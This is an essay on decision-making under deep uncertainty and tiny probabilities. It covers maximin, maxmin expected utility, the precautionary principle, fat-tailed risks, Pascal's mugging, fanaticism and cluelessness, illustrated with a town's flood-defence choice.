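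The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested weighing each option's worst result against its best. If α is the weight on the worst result, from 0 to 1, an option is worth α × worst + (1 − α) × best. For the town this gives:

- Full barrier: −60
- Partial defence: α × (−110) + (1 − α) × (−20) = −20 − 90α
- No defence: α × (−200) + (1 − α) × 0 = −200α

The council should build nothing if α is below about 0.18, the partial defence if it is between 0.18 and 0.44, and the full barrier if it is higher. At α = 1 the rule becomes maximin. The council has to choose α itself, and tide records can't determine it because α measures how cautious the council is. The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst results. If a moderate surge would cost an undefended town 199 million instead of 100 million, the value of building nothing would still be −200α.

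None of these rules explains the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. All four bets have a best result of $100 and a worst result of nothing, so anyone using these rules would be indifferent between them. She would also be ignoring her knowledge that exactly a third of the balls are red.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule called maxmin expected utility, which keeps such information. The agent starts with a set of probability assignments instead of one. She works out each option's expected utility under every assignment and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. With Ellsberg's urn, the lowest chances of winning are 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so the rule again gives the common choices, A over B and D over C.

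The town's council has two probability assignments, one from each group of engineers. With utility equal to money, they gave these expected values:

| Expected value in millions | First engineers | Second engineers | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full barrier | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Partial defence | −31 | −26 | −31 |
| No defence | −40 | −25 | −40 |

A council that takes both groups seriously would build the partial defence. Compared with building nothing, the defence would cost the council 1 million in expected value if the second group is right and save it 9 million if the first group is right.

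Climate policy offers a real example of such a set. Heal and Millner show twenty published estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, each a full probability distribution. Most of them put much of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C, but they disagree about the chance of much greater warming. Nobody can run the planet-wide experiment needed to settle which estimate is best. Averaging them would be hard to justify, because the climate models behind them draw on related data and nobody knows how far they share the same errors.

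Heal and Millner criticise maxmin expected utility for giving every probability assignment in the set equal standing and then evaluating each option only by the least favourable one. They describe a less extreme rule, the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent also judges how plausible each assignment is. She can then count poor results under some assignments against an option without judging it by the worst one alone.

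### What a remote possibility can decide

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin with the example of someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. To take the better job she must fly, and there is a very small chance that the plane will crash. Maximin compares only the worst possible outcomes, and death is worse than a poor job, so she must stay in New York. By the same reasoning, she should never cross a road for anything less important than her life.

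In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) describes a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug. Phillips-Robins concludes that this cannot be the right answer, since no drug is perfectly safe.

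Defenders of maximin can reply that both stories include the probabilities. Harsanyi was answering the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed maximin for choosing the basic rules of a society, not for choosing jobs. The people choosing those rules do not know what place they will have in the society, or even how likely they are to have any given place. But if maximin is only for cases without probabilities, it is harder to say which possibilities are too remote to count, and the choice can depend on which ones somebody thought to list.

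Suppose a councillor points out that an enormous wave would go over any defence and do 200 million of damage. The worst results are now −260 for the full barrier, −220 for the partial defence and −200 for no defence. Under maximin the council should build nothing, because in the worst case any money spent on defences would be wasted. Adding one far-fetched outcome to the table has made the full barrier, the most cautious option, rank last.

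Minimax regret gives the same answer after that addition, since the regrets in the new column are only 60, 20 and 0. But its answer depends on which options are listed. Suppose an insurer offers the town, in place of any defence, a policy that costs 70 million and pays 230 million after an extreme surge and nothing otherwise. The town's results would be −70 with no surge, −170 after a moderate one and −40 after an extreme one. The council would reject the policy, because its largest regret is 140 million. But the best result in an extreme surge is now −40 instead of −60, so the partial defence's largest regret rises from 50 to 70 million, while the full barrier's stays at 60. The council would therefore switch from the partial defence to the full barrier, and it is difficult to see why an option it rejects should change its choice among the others.

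With maxmin expected utility, the choice depends on which probabilities are in the set. If the council keeps the probability of a moderate surge at 20 per cent and includes one engineer's estimate of more than about 42 per cent for an extreme surge, it will build the full barrier, however many other engineers disagree. If it includes every possible probability, the rule becomes equivalent to maximin.

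These examples show that a cautious rule needs some test of which futures and estimates are plausible enough to consider. The council has to make this judgement, though it may only need to be approximate. The examples do not show that the worst case should count only in proportion to its probability.

### The precautionary principle

In law and public policy, the argument for caution usually appears as one of the many versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Someone who maximises expected value can accept that, since she never required certainty. The Wingspread statement, from a meeting in the United States later in the decade, goes further. It calls for precautions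 even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the stronger versions. He argues that precautions have dangers of their own, so a principle that forbids anything that might do serious harm will often forbid the precautions too. The town's barrier might trap a river flood behind it, and leaving the coast open might let in the sea. A council that must avoid both dangers can neither build the barrier nor leave the coast open. Phillips-Robins applies this argument to research on dangerous viruses, which might help prevent the next pandemic or might start it, and to artificial intelligence (AI), which might cure diseases or destroy humanity.

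According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, Sunstein suspects that the principle appeals to people anyway because they notice the losses a new technology might cause much more than the benefits they would lose by restricting it, and because they tend to assume natural things are safe. If he is right, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook the dangers of restriction. That would explain much of its popularity, but it isn't an argument against a version that weighs the dangers on both sides.

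Two philosophers have tried to write such a version. Stephen Gardiner's, from 2006, is based on Rawls's conditions for using maximin. He thinks that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if:

- the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees;
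- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

These conditions exclude the job in Chicago, because the traveller knows that flying is very safe and cares a great deal about the better job. They also exclude the wave that no defence could stop, unless someone has evidence that it could really happen. They do not justify the full barrier for the town as first described, because the council accepts its engineers' probabilities and would be glad to save the extra 40 million that the barrier costs compared with the partial defence. The case for the barrier would be much stronger if the engineers' methods turned out to be worthless and a loss of 110 million would bankrupt the town.

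These conditions make the principle apply much less often. Whether it applies may also depend as much on values as on evidence. Two people could agree about every scientific fact concerning AI and still differ on whether to choose by the worst case. If one of them hopes AI will cure cancer, she cares a good deal about the possible gains, so Gardiner's conditions would not allow her to use the principle. The other might meet all the conditions if he believes that humanity can flourish without advanced AI and that the danger is extinction.

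Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle, set out in a 2014 book, is more flexible. Each application states how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution follows. Steel also requires the precaution to be consistent, which means that the same standard of harm and evidence must not count against the precaution itself. It must also be efficient, so if several precautions pass, the least costly is preferable.

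Suppose the council's rule is to prevent any loss above 100 million for which hydrologists can describe a credible mechanism. The rule covers an extreme surge, and only the full barrier would keep the loss from one below 100 million. If hydrologists can explain just as credibly how the barrier would trap a river flood and cause 150 million of damage, the barrier fails the consistency test, and the council must look for another design. If they can only say that nobody has ruled out such a flood, the barrier passes. This answers Sunstein's charge that precaution forbids everything, at least where the evidence for the two dangers is unequal. Where it is equal, the principle does not settle the choice, and the council would have to compare the harms in some other way.

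Critics then ask how the council should set the standard of evidence. Phillips-Robins argues that any sensible threshold must be a probability, and a different one for each danger. A 0.01 per cent chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 per cent chance of a new virus escaping from a laboratory might not. Once officials have numbers that good, he says, they might as well use them in a full comparison of costs and benefits. But people can often tell that a danger is credible without knowing how likely it is. An engineer who finds a crack in a sea wall, for example, has reason to take the danger seriously before she has worked out the chance that the wall will fail. Applying the threshold also requires much less than the full comparison, which needs a probability for every outcome.

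Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the precautionary principle offers much help with AI. The possible harm is certainly serious enough, but experts disagree so much that it is unclear whether the evidence meets the usual threshold. Even if it does, a regulator, or a developer considering its own precautions, could not use the principle to weigh the danger against the lost benefits. Ethics Unwrapped still thinks "better safe than sorry" is not bad advice when experts talk about an apocalypse.

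### Caution on behalf of the public

A person betting her own $100 may be as cautious as she likes, but a government chooses for other people, some of whom may not share its caution. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve has argued that it is still acceptable for a government to be somewhat averse to unknown odds.

He imagines a health official with two patients, Ayan and Bashir, who will both be severely disabled without treatment. On his scale of lifetime well-being, each would have 30 if the treatment failed and 80 if it worked. A familiar treatment has an even chance of curing both or neither, so its expected value for each of them is 55. A new one will also cure both or neither, but the limited evidence puts its chance of success anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, so its expected value for each is between 40 and 70.

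Voorhoeve thinks the official need not pick a number from within that range, because that would go beyond the evidence. He then applies Hurwicz's idea to the range of expected values instead of the best and worst outcomes. If the official gives a weight of 0.6 to the lower end, the new treatment is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 to each patient. The official may therefore prefer the familiar treatment, even if side effects reduce its value by up to 3 points. For similar reasons, Voorhoeve thinks a government may spend more to reduce deaths from a new pandemic, whose probability is very unclear, than to reduce deaths from traffic accidents.

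His case for modest caution in public decisions relies partly on what citizens want. He cites experiments in which many people are averse to unknown odds or neutral about them and few seek them out, which would make a little aversion a fair compromise. Kocher and colleagues' results weaken this step, because most of their participants were neutral, and whether the rest avoided or sought unknown odds depended on the bet. His first argument, that rationality does not require anyone to invent a precise probability, would be a safer basis for caution.

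An official who follows that argument may violate Savage's sure-thing principle, as Voorhoeve accepts. He thinks the demand to respect such principles and the permission to be cautious when evidence is poor are both attractive but conflict, and that there are several reasonable ways to resolve the conflict. The argument also has a practical drawback. Suppose a government's best estimate is that a million spent on road safety would save more lives than a million spent on pandemics. If it spends the money on pandemics because their probability is less clear, it expects to save fewer people, and it would have to justify that to the families of those who die on the roads.

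### The case for comparing costs and benefits

Phillips-Robins opposes even this much departure from expected value. His essay proposes changes to Circular A-4, the guidance US agencies use to assess the costs and benefits of their regulations. He wants agencies to apply the same cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could kill tens of millions of people or end humanity, including those from engineered viruses and AI. He considers the precautionary principle unjustified in theory and too vague in practice. He also thinks cost-benefit analysis is so entrenched that trying to replace it would be futile.

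Phillips-Robins argues on theoretical grounds that deep uncertainty makes no sense for someone who has to act. People may say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the subway to work, which they would not do if they thought an attack at all likely. An official who does nothing about a danger is making a bet too. Phillips-Robins follows the economist Milton Friedman in concluding that we can treat people as if they had assigned probabilities to everything.

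Ellsberg's urn is a counterexample to that last claim, because no probabilities fit the choices people commonly make. Even when some probabilities do fit, we can rarely infer them from a choice precisely enough to use them. If the council gives a moderate surge a 20 per cent chance and builds the partial defence, we can infer only that it puts the chance of an extreme surge between just under 2 per cent and about 42 per cent. The argument does show that officials are still responsible for a judgement they refuse to state.

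Phillips-Robins is more persuasive about human error. Sceptics point out that people's probability estimates for distant events are often worthless and that psychological biases distort them. He replies that the same biases affect intuitions and rules of thumb, including precautionary ones. An official who writes an estimate down can at least check and improve it as evidence comes in.

His practical objection is that an official advised to "take precautions" still doesn't know which ones to take. No available policy rules out a pandemic, so if she compares policies only by their worst outcomes, they may all look alike, even though one halves the chance of disaster and another does almost nothing. To divide a limited budget among vaccines, laboratory safety and disease monitoring, she needs some idea of how much each would reduce the danger. Steel's requirement of efficiency would help her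 find the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but it wouldn't help her decide what level is worth paying for.

Phillips-Robins also concedes that the standard method can break down for the dangers he most wants it to cover. The problem is fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Men's heights follow a bell curve closely enough that nobody is nine feet tall, but changes in share prices have fat tails. Between 1871 and 2021 the largest monthly rise in the main American share index was 50.3 per cent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, it would have been about 16 per cent. Deaths from pandemics and wars also have fat tails, so the few worst events account for most of the deaths.

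The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that in climate policy the shape of the tail can matter more than the central estimate. Phillips-Robins cites a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause more than 5°C of warming. The available data fit both a bell curve, which leaves little chance of more than about 6°C, and a fat-tailed distribution, which puts the chance of more than 10°C above 1 per cent.

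Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that, under certain assumptions about uncertainty and about how much people dislike losing what little they have left, the expected loss from climate change is infinite. In a simplified case, each further degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does twice as much harm. Every degree then adds the same amount to the expected harm, so the total grows without limit. If the distribution has a fat enough tail, the probabilities fall more slowly than this, and the total can be infinite even if the harm grows more slowly too. Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would mean that society should spend almost everything it has to reduce the danger.

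Phillips-Robins replies that the loss cannot be infinite, because nothing worse can happen to humanity than extinction, and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. An analyst can therefore put a limit on the loss, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit. In the simplified case, stopping the sum after twenty degrees gives twice the expected harm of stopping after ten. Phillips-Robins accepts that any limit is somewhat arbitrary. He recommends that agencies treat the numbers as a rough guide and give a separate argument in words for any policy that relies on them.

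Maximin and expected-value analysis are more alike than they first appear, because both depend on a judgement about the most extreme outcomes. A council using maximin has to decide which futures are realistic enough to list, and an agency adding up expected losses from a fat-tailed danger has to decide how far along the tail to go. That judgement may determine the answer before either rule is applied. Cost-benefit analysis still has the advantage when agencies must choose between several precautions, because it can distinguish a policy that halves a danger from one that barely changes it. The case for extra caution is stronger when the probabilities are untrustworthy, the worst outcome is both realistic and unacceptable, and people would have to give up little they value to avoid it.

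## Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Phillips-Robins could put a limit on the loss from climate change because nothing worse can happen to humanity than extinction. But extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later, and if those lives count, the limit is much harder to find. Without a limit, a very unlikely scenario can determine which option has the highest expected value, much as a far-fetched wave determined the town's choice under maximin.

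Suppose an official lists possible disasters. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is one. The second is a tenth as likely but would kill a hundred times as many people, so the expected number is ten. If the list continues like this, expected deaths grow tenfold with each line, and the least likely disaster accounts for most of the total. As the list gets longer, the total grows without limit as long as the harm keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks.

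### Pascal's mugging

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this problem into a story called "Pascal's Mugging", named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly reward. In Kaczmarek's version, from *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises in return to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people (10¹⁵) in another dimension.

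You don't believe him, but suppose you give him a one in a trillion chance of telling the truth. The expected number of lives saved is then 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = 1,000, far more than you could save by giving the change to charity. You tell him that your credence is only one in 10²⁰, which reduces the expected number to a hundred-thousandth of a life. He then promises to save 10³⁰ people instead, which raises it to ten billion. The same calculation applies to expected deaths if he threatens to kill people rather than promising to save them.

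It is sensible to believe a stranger less the more he promises, but this protects you only if your credence falls at least as fast as the promised amount rises. If he multiplies the amount by a million, your credence has to fall by at least the same factor, and this has to hold for every number he can name. It isn't obvious that anyone's experience of strangers justifies such precise doubt.

### Dyson's Wager and the definition of fanaticism

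The problem can also arise when nobody is lying. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a choice called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity would use it to buy bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. Another researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that your donation makes this happen might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Someone who maximises expected value would fund the research, even if the bednets could save a billion people.

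The argument does not need infinite numbers. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that

V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must agree, since any V greater than v/ε is large enough. Russell (2021) also states the view for harms in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

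Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson gives that reaction little weight because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He also thinks the few philosophers who accept fanaticism usually do so only because expected value theory implies it. His own arguments start from weaker assumptions, though he assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it.

### A chain of good trades

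In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers your chance of getting any by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

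Wilkinson makes the same argument with lives saved, and credits it to Beckstead. He starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better, and saving a far larger number with probability 0.999999² seems better still. After about 20.7 million steps, the probability is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, then the last is better than the first, and fanaticism is true.

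Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical. It may be timid, which means that in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may be intransitive, like the preferences of the professor who paid $60 to end up with the contract he started with. They set intransitivity aside and examine the drawbacks of timidity and recklessness.

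Timidity looks reasonable if the devil's ticket is already good for a billion years, but a timid person must take the same attitude to prizes she will probably never get. Suppose a raffle ticket gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and she considers this at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. The raffle is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 people 99 per cent of the time and 999 people otherwise, which is surely an improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 changes of this kind, a win saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people 99 per cent of the time and nobody otherwise. She now has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving that many people, which she considers no better than the original ticket, even though every change was an improvement.

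### Gambles with the same structure

Wilkinson admits that some people would rather refuse one of the trades than accept fanaticism, so he tries to show that they will then rank other gambles inconsistently. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is no better than saving 1,000 people for certain. We then ask her about saving just one person for certain.

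Someone may prefer a one in a billion chance of saving a trillion people to saving one person for certain. If both prizes are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between a one in a billion chance of saving a quadrillion people and saving 1,000 for certain, and she no longer prefers the gamble. Her ranking has changed even though the probabilities and the ratio between the prizes are the same. Wilkinson grants that this would be sensible for dollars or apples, because the first dollar may matter more than the hundredth. He thinks it makes no sense for lives, because the thousandth life is worth as much as the first.

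Alternatively, she may think that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than a certain good, even curing one headache. Then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where no benefit at the lower one is better than the slightest benefit at the higher one. Otherwise we could build another chain of trades. If the break came at 1 per cent, a 0.999999 per cent chance of saving a billion lives would be no better than a 1 per cent chance of curing a headache.

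Someone with a bounded utility function already accepts that each extra life adds less value as the total approaches a limit, so she would reject Wilkinson's claim that the thousandth life must count as much as the first. It is harder to see how anyone could defend treating two nearly identical probabilities very differently.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

If extra value counts for less as the world's total approaches a limit, then saving a life today achieves less if people in the past were happier, because their happiness brings the total closer to that limit. The choice between funding bednets and funding positronium research could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, and it should not.

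An opponent of fanaticism could avoid this by insisting that adding the same value to every outcome never changes which gamble is better. Wilkinson argues that she would still face a problem if she didn't know how good the past was. His proof uses stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone agrees that the dominating gamble is better, and even people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak allows, can accept this.

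On its own, a tiny chance of a huge benefit does not dominate a small certain benefit, because the certain benefit is much more likely to reach low levels of value. Uncertainty about the past can change this. Saving one life for certain determines whether the total value of history reaches any given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by one life or less. A gamble that succeeds one time in a billion can make up a very large shortfall when it does succeed. If the value of the past could lie anywhere in a wide enough range, the total is less likely to fall short by one life or less than the gamble is to succeed and make up the shortfall, so the gamble is more likely to reach the level.

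Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has very fat tails. If half the probability lies within a billion lives of the middle, a one in a billion chance of a large enough prize dominates saving one life for certain. According to Wilkinson, the philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has a similar effect. If so, dominance alone would commit opponents of fanaticism to accepting many long shots.

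Wilkinson then moves the example to the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Suppose his opponent could spend years finding out exactly how good life there was. She would then know how much value the past adds to every outcome and, whatever the amount, would judge the gamble no better than saving one life. But before doing the research, she must prefer the gamble. She knows which judgement she would reach if she knew more, yet she cannot adopt it now. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

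The result helps fanatics less than it seems to. A Cauchy distribution has no expected value, so comparing the two options by expected value gives no answer in this case. Fanatics, too, would predictably change their minds.

### The costs of recklessness

That change of mind comes from the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximises expected value without any limit on value therefore prefers a ticket to any prize it could pay. She knows before she looks that, whatever prize she sees, she will wish she had a fresh ticket instead. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless person can face a gamble of this kind, whether or not she maximises expected utility, unless she rejects the even more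 basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Reckless people may also become obsessed with infinity, because any chance of an infinite good outweighs every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost sure no infinite good is possible. Its people can build a utopia or keep looking for an infinite good. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure will make them more confident that the search is hopeless, but perhaps never certain, so they will carry on.

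Your preferences may be reckless even if you reject recklessness. Suppose you treat doubts about which moral theory is right like doubts about facts, and maximise expected utility across the theories. Beckstead and Thomas show that if you have any credence in a reckless theory, and you also follow the theories wherever they agree, your preferences will be reckless. They think this could just as well be a reason to handle moral doubt differently.

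### Limiting utility

A bounded utility function would limit how bad any disaster on the official's list could be. Suppose she measures the badness of n deaths as n/(n + 1 million), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. One certain death then has a badness of about a millionth, while a one in a billion chance of a disaster of any size has an expected badness of less than a billionth. She will therefore choose to prevent the certain death.

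But on her scale, a billion deaths have a badness of 0.9990 and eight billion a badness of 0.9999. She would therefore choose a 99.9 per cent chance of everyone alive dying over the certain death of a billion people, because 0.999 × 0.9999 is slightly less than 0.9990. Replacing the million with a larger constant would only move the problem to larger disasters. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially hard to believe, because another year of suffering does not seem to matter less when many have come before it.

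### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the idea in 2019. According to Wilkinson, Monton argues that because we live only once, someone who takes one-in-a-billion gambles will almost certainly die before any of them succeeds. The long-run argument therefore gives her no reason to take them. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on gambles by countless people, and some of those gambles will succeed. This reply works much better for odds of one in a billion than for odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, unless the universe contains vastly more people than have ever lived on Earth.

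The simplest version of Monton's rule fails because we can always divide an outcome into less likely ones. A town council that ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 should still plan for an extreme surge with a probability of 0.1. But if its engineers list each surge height separately, to the nearest millimetre, each may fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. The council would rank an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end, up to a set probability, except to break ties. Dividing the surge by height would then make no difference. The threshold still causes a problem, though, because if it lies between two almost equal probabilities, the lower chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than the higher chance of creating a single life.

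Ignored dangers can also add up, as Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 risk of death every day has about an 84 per cent chance of dying from it within a century.

Tarsney's main objection is that in practice we rarely face tiny probabilities of this kind. A voter's candidate may already have a 50 per cent chance of winning, which her vote raises very slightly. Someone working to prevent human extinction likewise hopes to lower a probability that is neither close to zero nor close to one. A person who ignores the most extreme 0.01 per cent of outcomes will therefore weigh a minute reduction in a 50 per cent chance of extinction just as someone maximising expected value would. A person whose utility is bounded may also prefer that reduction to saving one life, because if she thinks the future will probably be very good, saving one life adds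 very little to her utility in most futures.

A stricter opponent of fanaticism would always prefer a certain improvement to a small enough change in probability. Tarsney shows that this preference leads in a circle. Suppose she holds a lottery with 1,000 equally likely numbers, which saves 1,001 people whichever number comes up. We offer to save one more person on every number in exchange for 1,001 fewer on number 1. The improvement is certain and the loss has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so she accepts. We then make the same offer for number 2, and so on. She accepts every trade, but after all 1,000, the lottery saves 1,000 people whichever number comes up, one fewer than at the start. With a smaller threshold, the circle would take more trades.

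She could avoid this by denying that saving more people for certain is better, or by allowing her preferences to be circular. Tarsney prefers a third answer, that rational people may have no preference at all between some of these options. She could then accept many of the trades, but her earlier choices would commit her to refusing the last one. He claims only to have shown that critics of fanaticism should not demand the opposite in every case, not to have refuted fanaticism.

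### Muggers and honest long shots

Kaczmarek thinks both sides have been wrong to treat mugging as just another long shot. He compares the mugger with a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, he would pay the warlord but not the mugger.

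Kaczmarek argues that the offers differ in how much you would have to change your picture of the world if each worked out. Ten heads in a row have a probability of only 1 in 1,024, but they would not surprise anyone who understands coins. Snow in Los Angeles would be unusual weather. A spell that saved people in another dimension would overturn most of what you believe about how the world works. Kaczmarek concludes that you may ignore an outcome if it could happen only on theories that, even taken together, you hardly believe at all. The mugger gains nothing by raising his number, because sooner or later he must promise something that no person could do.

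Kaczmarek would still take some outcomes seriously even if they seem outlandish on one theory. Suppose he has built a device in his garage that will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is true. If he thinks the theories are equally likely, he obviously should not switch it on. A danger that follows from a theory with serious support is therefore not a mugging, even if other experts find it absurd. But Kaczmarek still has to say how little credence a theory must have before he can ignore the dangers it predicts, and that threshold may be as arbitrary as one for outcomes.

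### One in a billion and one in twenty

Some arguments about speculative dangers do rely on tiny probabilities. Bostrom estimated that a future civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10⁵² human lives in digital form. If we give that estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point saves an expected 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's own figure, as Tarsney quotes it, is only 10²⁰, but saving either number would outweigh almost anything else we could do. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has reason to distrust this argument, whatever they think of the danger.

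A danger with a probability of several per cent is different from one with a tiny probability. If an engineered pandemic had a 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected death toll would be 400 million, not counting future people. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 or has a bounded utility function would still have to take this risk seriously. A sceptic could dismiss it only by disputing the 5 per cent. The same applies to advanced AI, if expert estimates of several per cent are credible.

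Even then, the case for a particular precaution depends on how much it would lower the probability. At the $2,000 per life in Wilkinson's example, a million dollars of bednets would save 500 people. A million dollars spent on preventing extinction would have to lower its probability by about 1 in 16 million to save as many people now alive in expectation. A government programme that cut the probability from 5 to 4 per cent would save 80 million people in expectation, which could justify a very large budget without counting future generations. A donor whose million dollars lowered it by one in a billion would save only eight people in expectation, and she would have to count people who might live later to prefer this to bednets.

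## When no probability can be justified

The donor in the last example knew what her million dollars would buy, a one-in-a-billion fall in the probability of extinction. Donors can rarely justify such a figure, and sometimes nobody can say whether an action would make a disaster more or less likely. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases expected value gives us no reason to prefer one action to another. If they are right, fear of the disaster may give us no reason either, because a precaution makes sense only if we can expect it to help.

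### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Someone with imprecise credences has a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. One rule for choosing with such a set is maxmin expected utility, which compares options by their lowest expected utility across the set. Maximality is more permissive. Under this rule, an agent prefers A to B only if A has the higher expected utility under every assignment in the set. She may choose any option unless she prefers another to it.

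The council has probabilities from two groups of engineers. Suppose a third group expects much stormier seas and gives a probability of 0.2 for no surge, 0.3 for a moderate surge and 0.5 for an extreme one.

| Expected value in millions | First group (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Second group (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | Third group (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full barrier | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Partial defence | −31 | −26 | −68 |
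| No defence | −40 | −25 | −130 |

If the council considers only the first two groups' figures, it should rule out the full barrier, because the partial defence is better on both sets. It may build the partial defence or build nothing, since the groups disagree about which is better. If it also takes the third group seriously, it may choose any of the three options. Under maxmin expected utility, it would have to build the barrier.

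Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose the council listens only to the first two groups, and the regional government offers half a million towards the partial defence. If the council had been indifferent between the partial defence and nothing, any subsidy would make it prefer the partial defence. But on the second group's figures, building nothing is still better by half a million, so the council still has no preference. With a grant of 2 million, the council would prefer the partial defence, because it would be better on both sets of figures.

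*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using sets of probabilities under deep uncertainty. Any exact number would be arbitrary, and thin evidence is compatible with many different numbers. The council could try to recover a single number by taking a weighted average of the groups' figures, but Kollin and colleagues think it borders on incoherence to admit that exact probabilities are arbitrary and then demand exact weights for them.

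Maximality is attractive because it never makes an agent prefer one option to another that is better under some of the probabilities she takes seriously. Oddly, it can also permit an option that is best under none of the probabilities in the set, which Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers its main fault. If the council considered only the second and third groups' figures, building nothing would be best on one set and building the full barrier would be best on the other. Maximality would still permit the partial defence, because neither alternative beats it on both sets. This seems sensible here, since the partial defence is only 1 million worse than the best option on the second group's figures and 8 million worse on the third's.

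### Simple and complex cluelessness

Mogensen retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a good deed had terrible consequences that nobody could have foreseen at the time. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are all in Kühberger's position, because the effects of our actions spread through the rest of history and the effects we can't foresee matter far more than those we can. Someone who judges actions by their total consequences is therefore clueless, meaning she has no justified view on which of two actions is better.

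One reply is that expected value theory is meant for people who cannot foresee results. Kühberger had no more reason to think that the drowning boy would become a tyrant than that he would stop one. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls such cases simple and argues, against Lenman, that they are harmless. The principle of indifference lets us treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so they make no difference to the expected value of the rescue. The same principle gave the council conflicting answers about wave heights, because the possibilities could be divided up in several ways. It is safer here because every story in which the rescue leads to disaster has a matching one in which letting the boy drown does.

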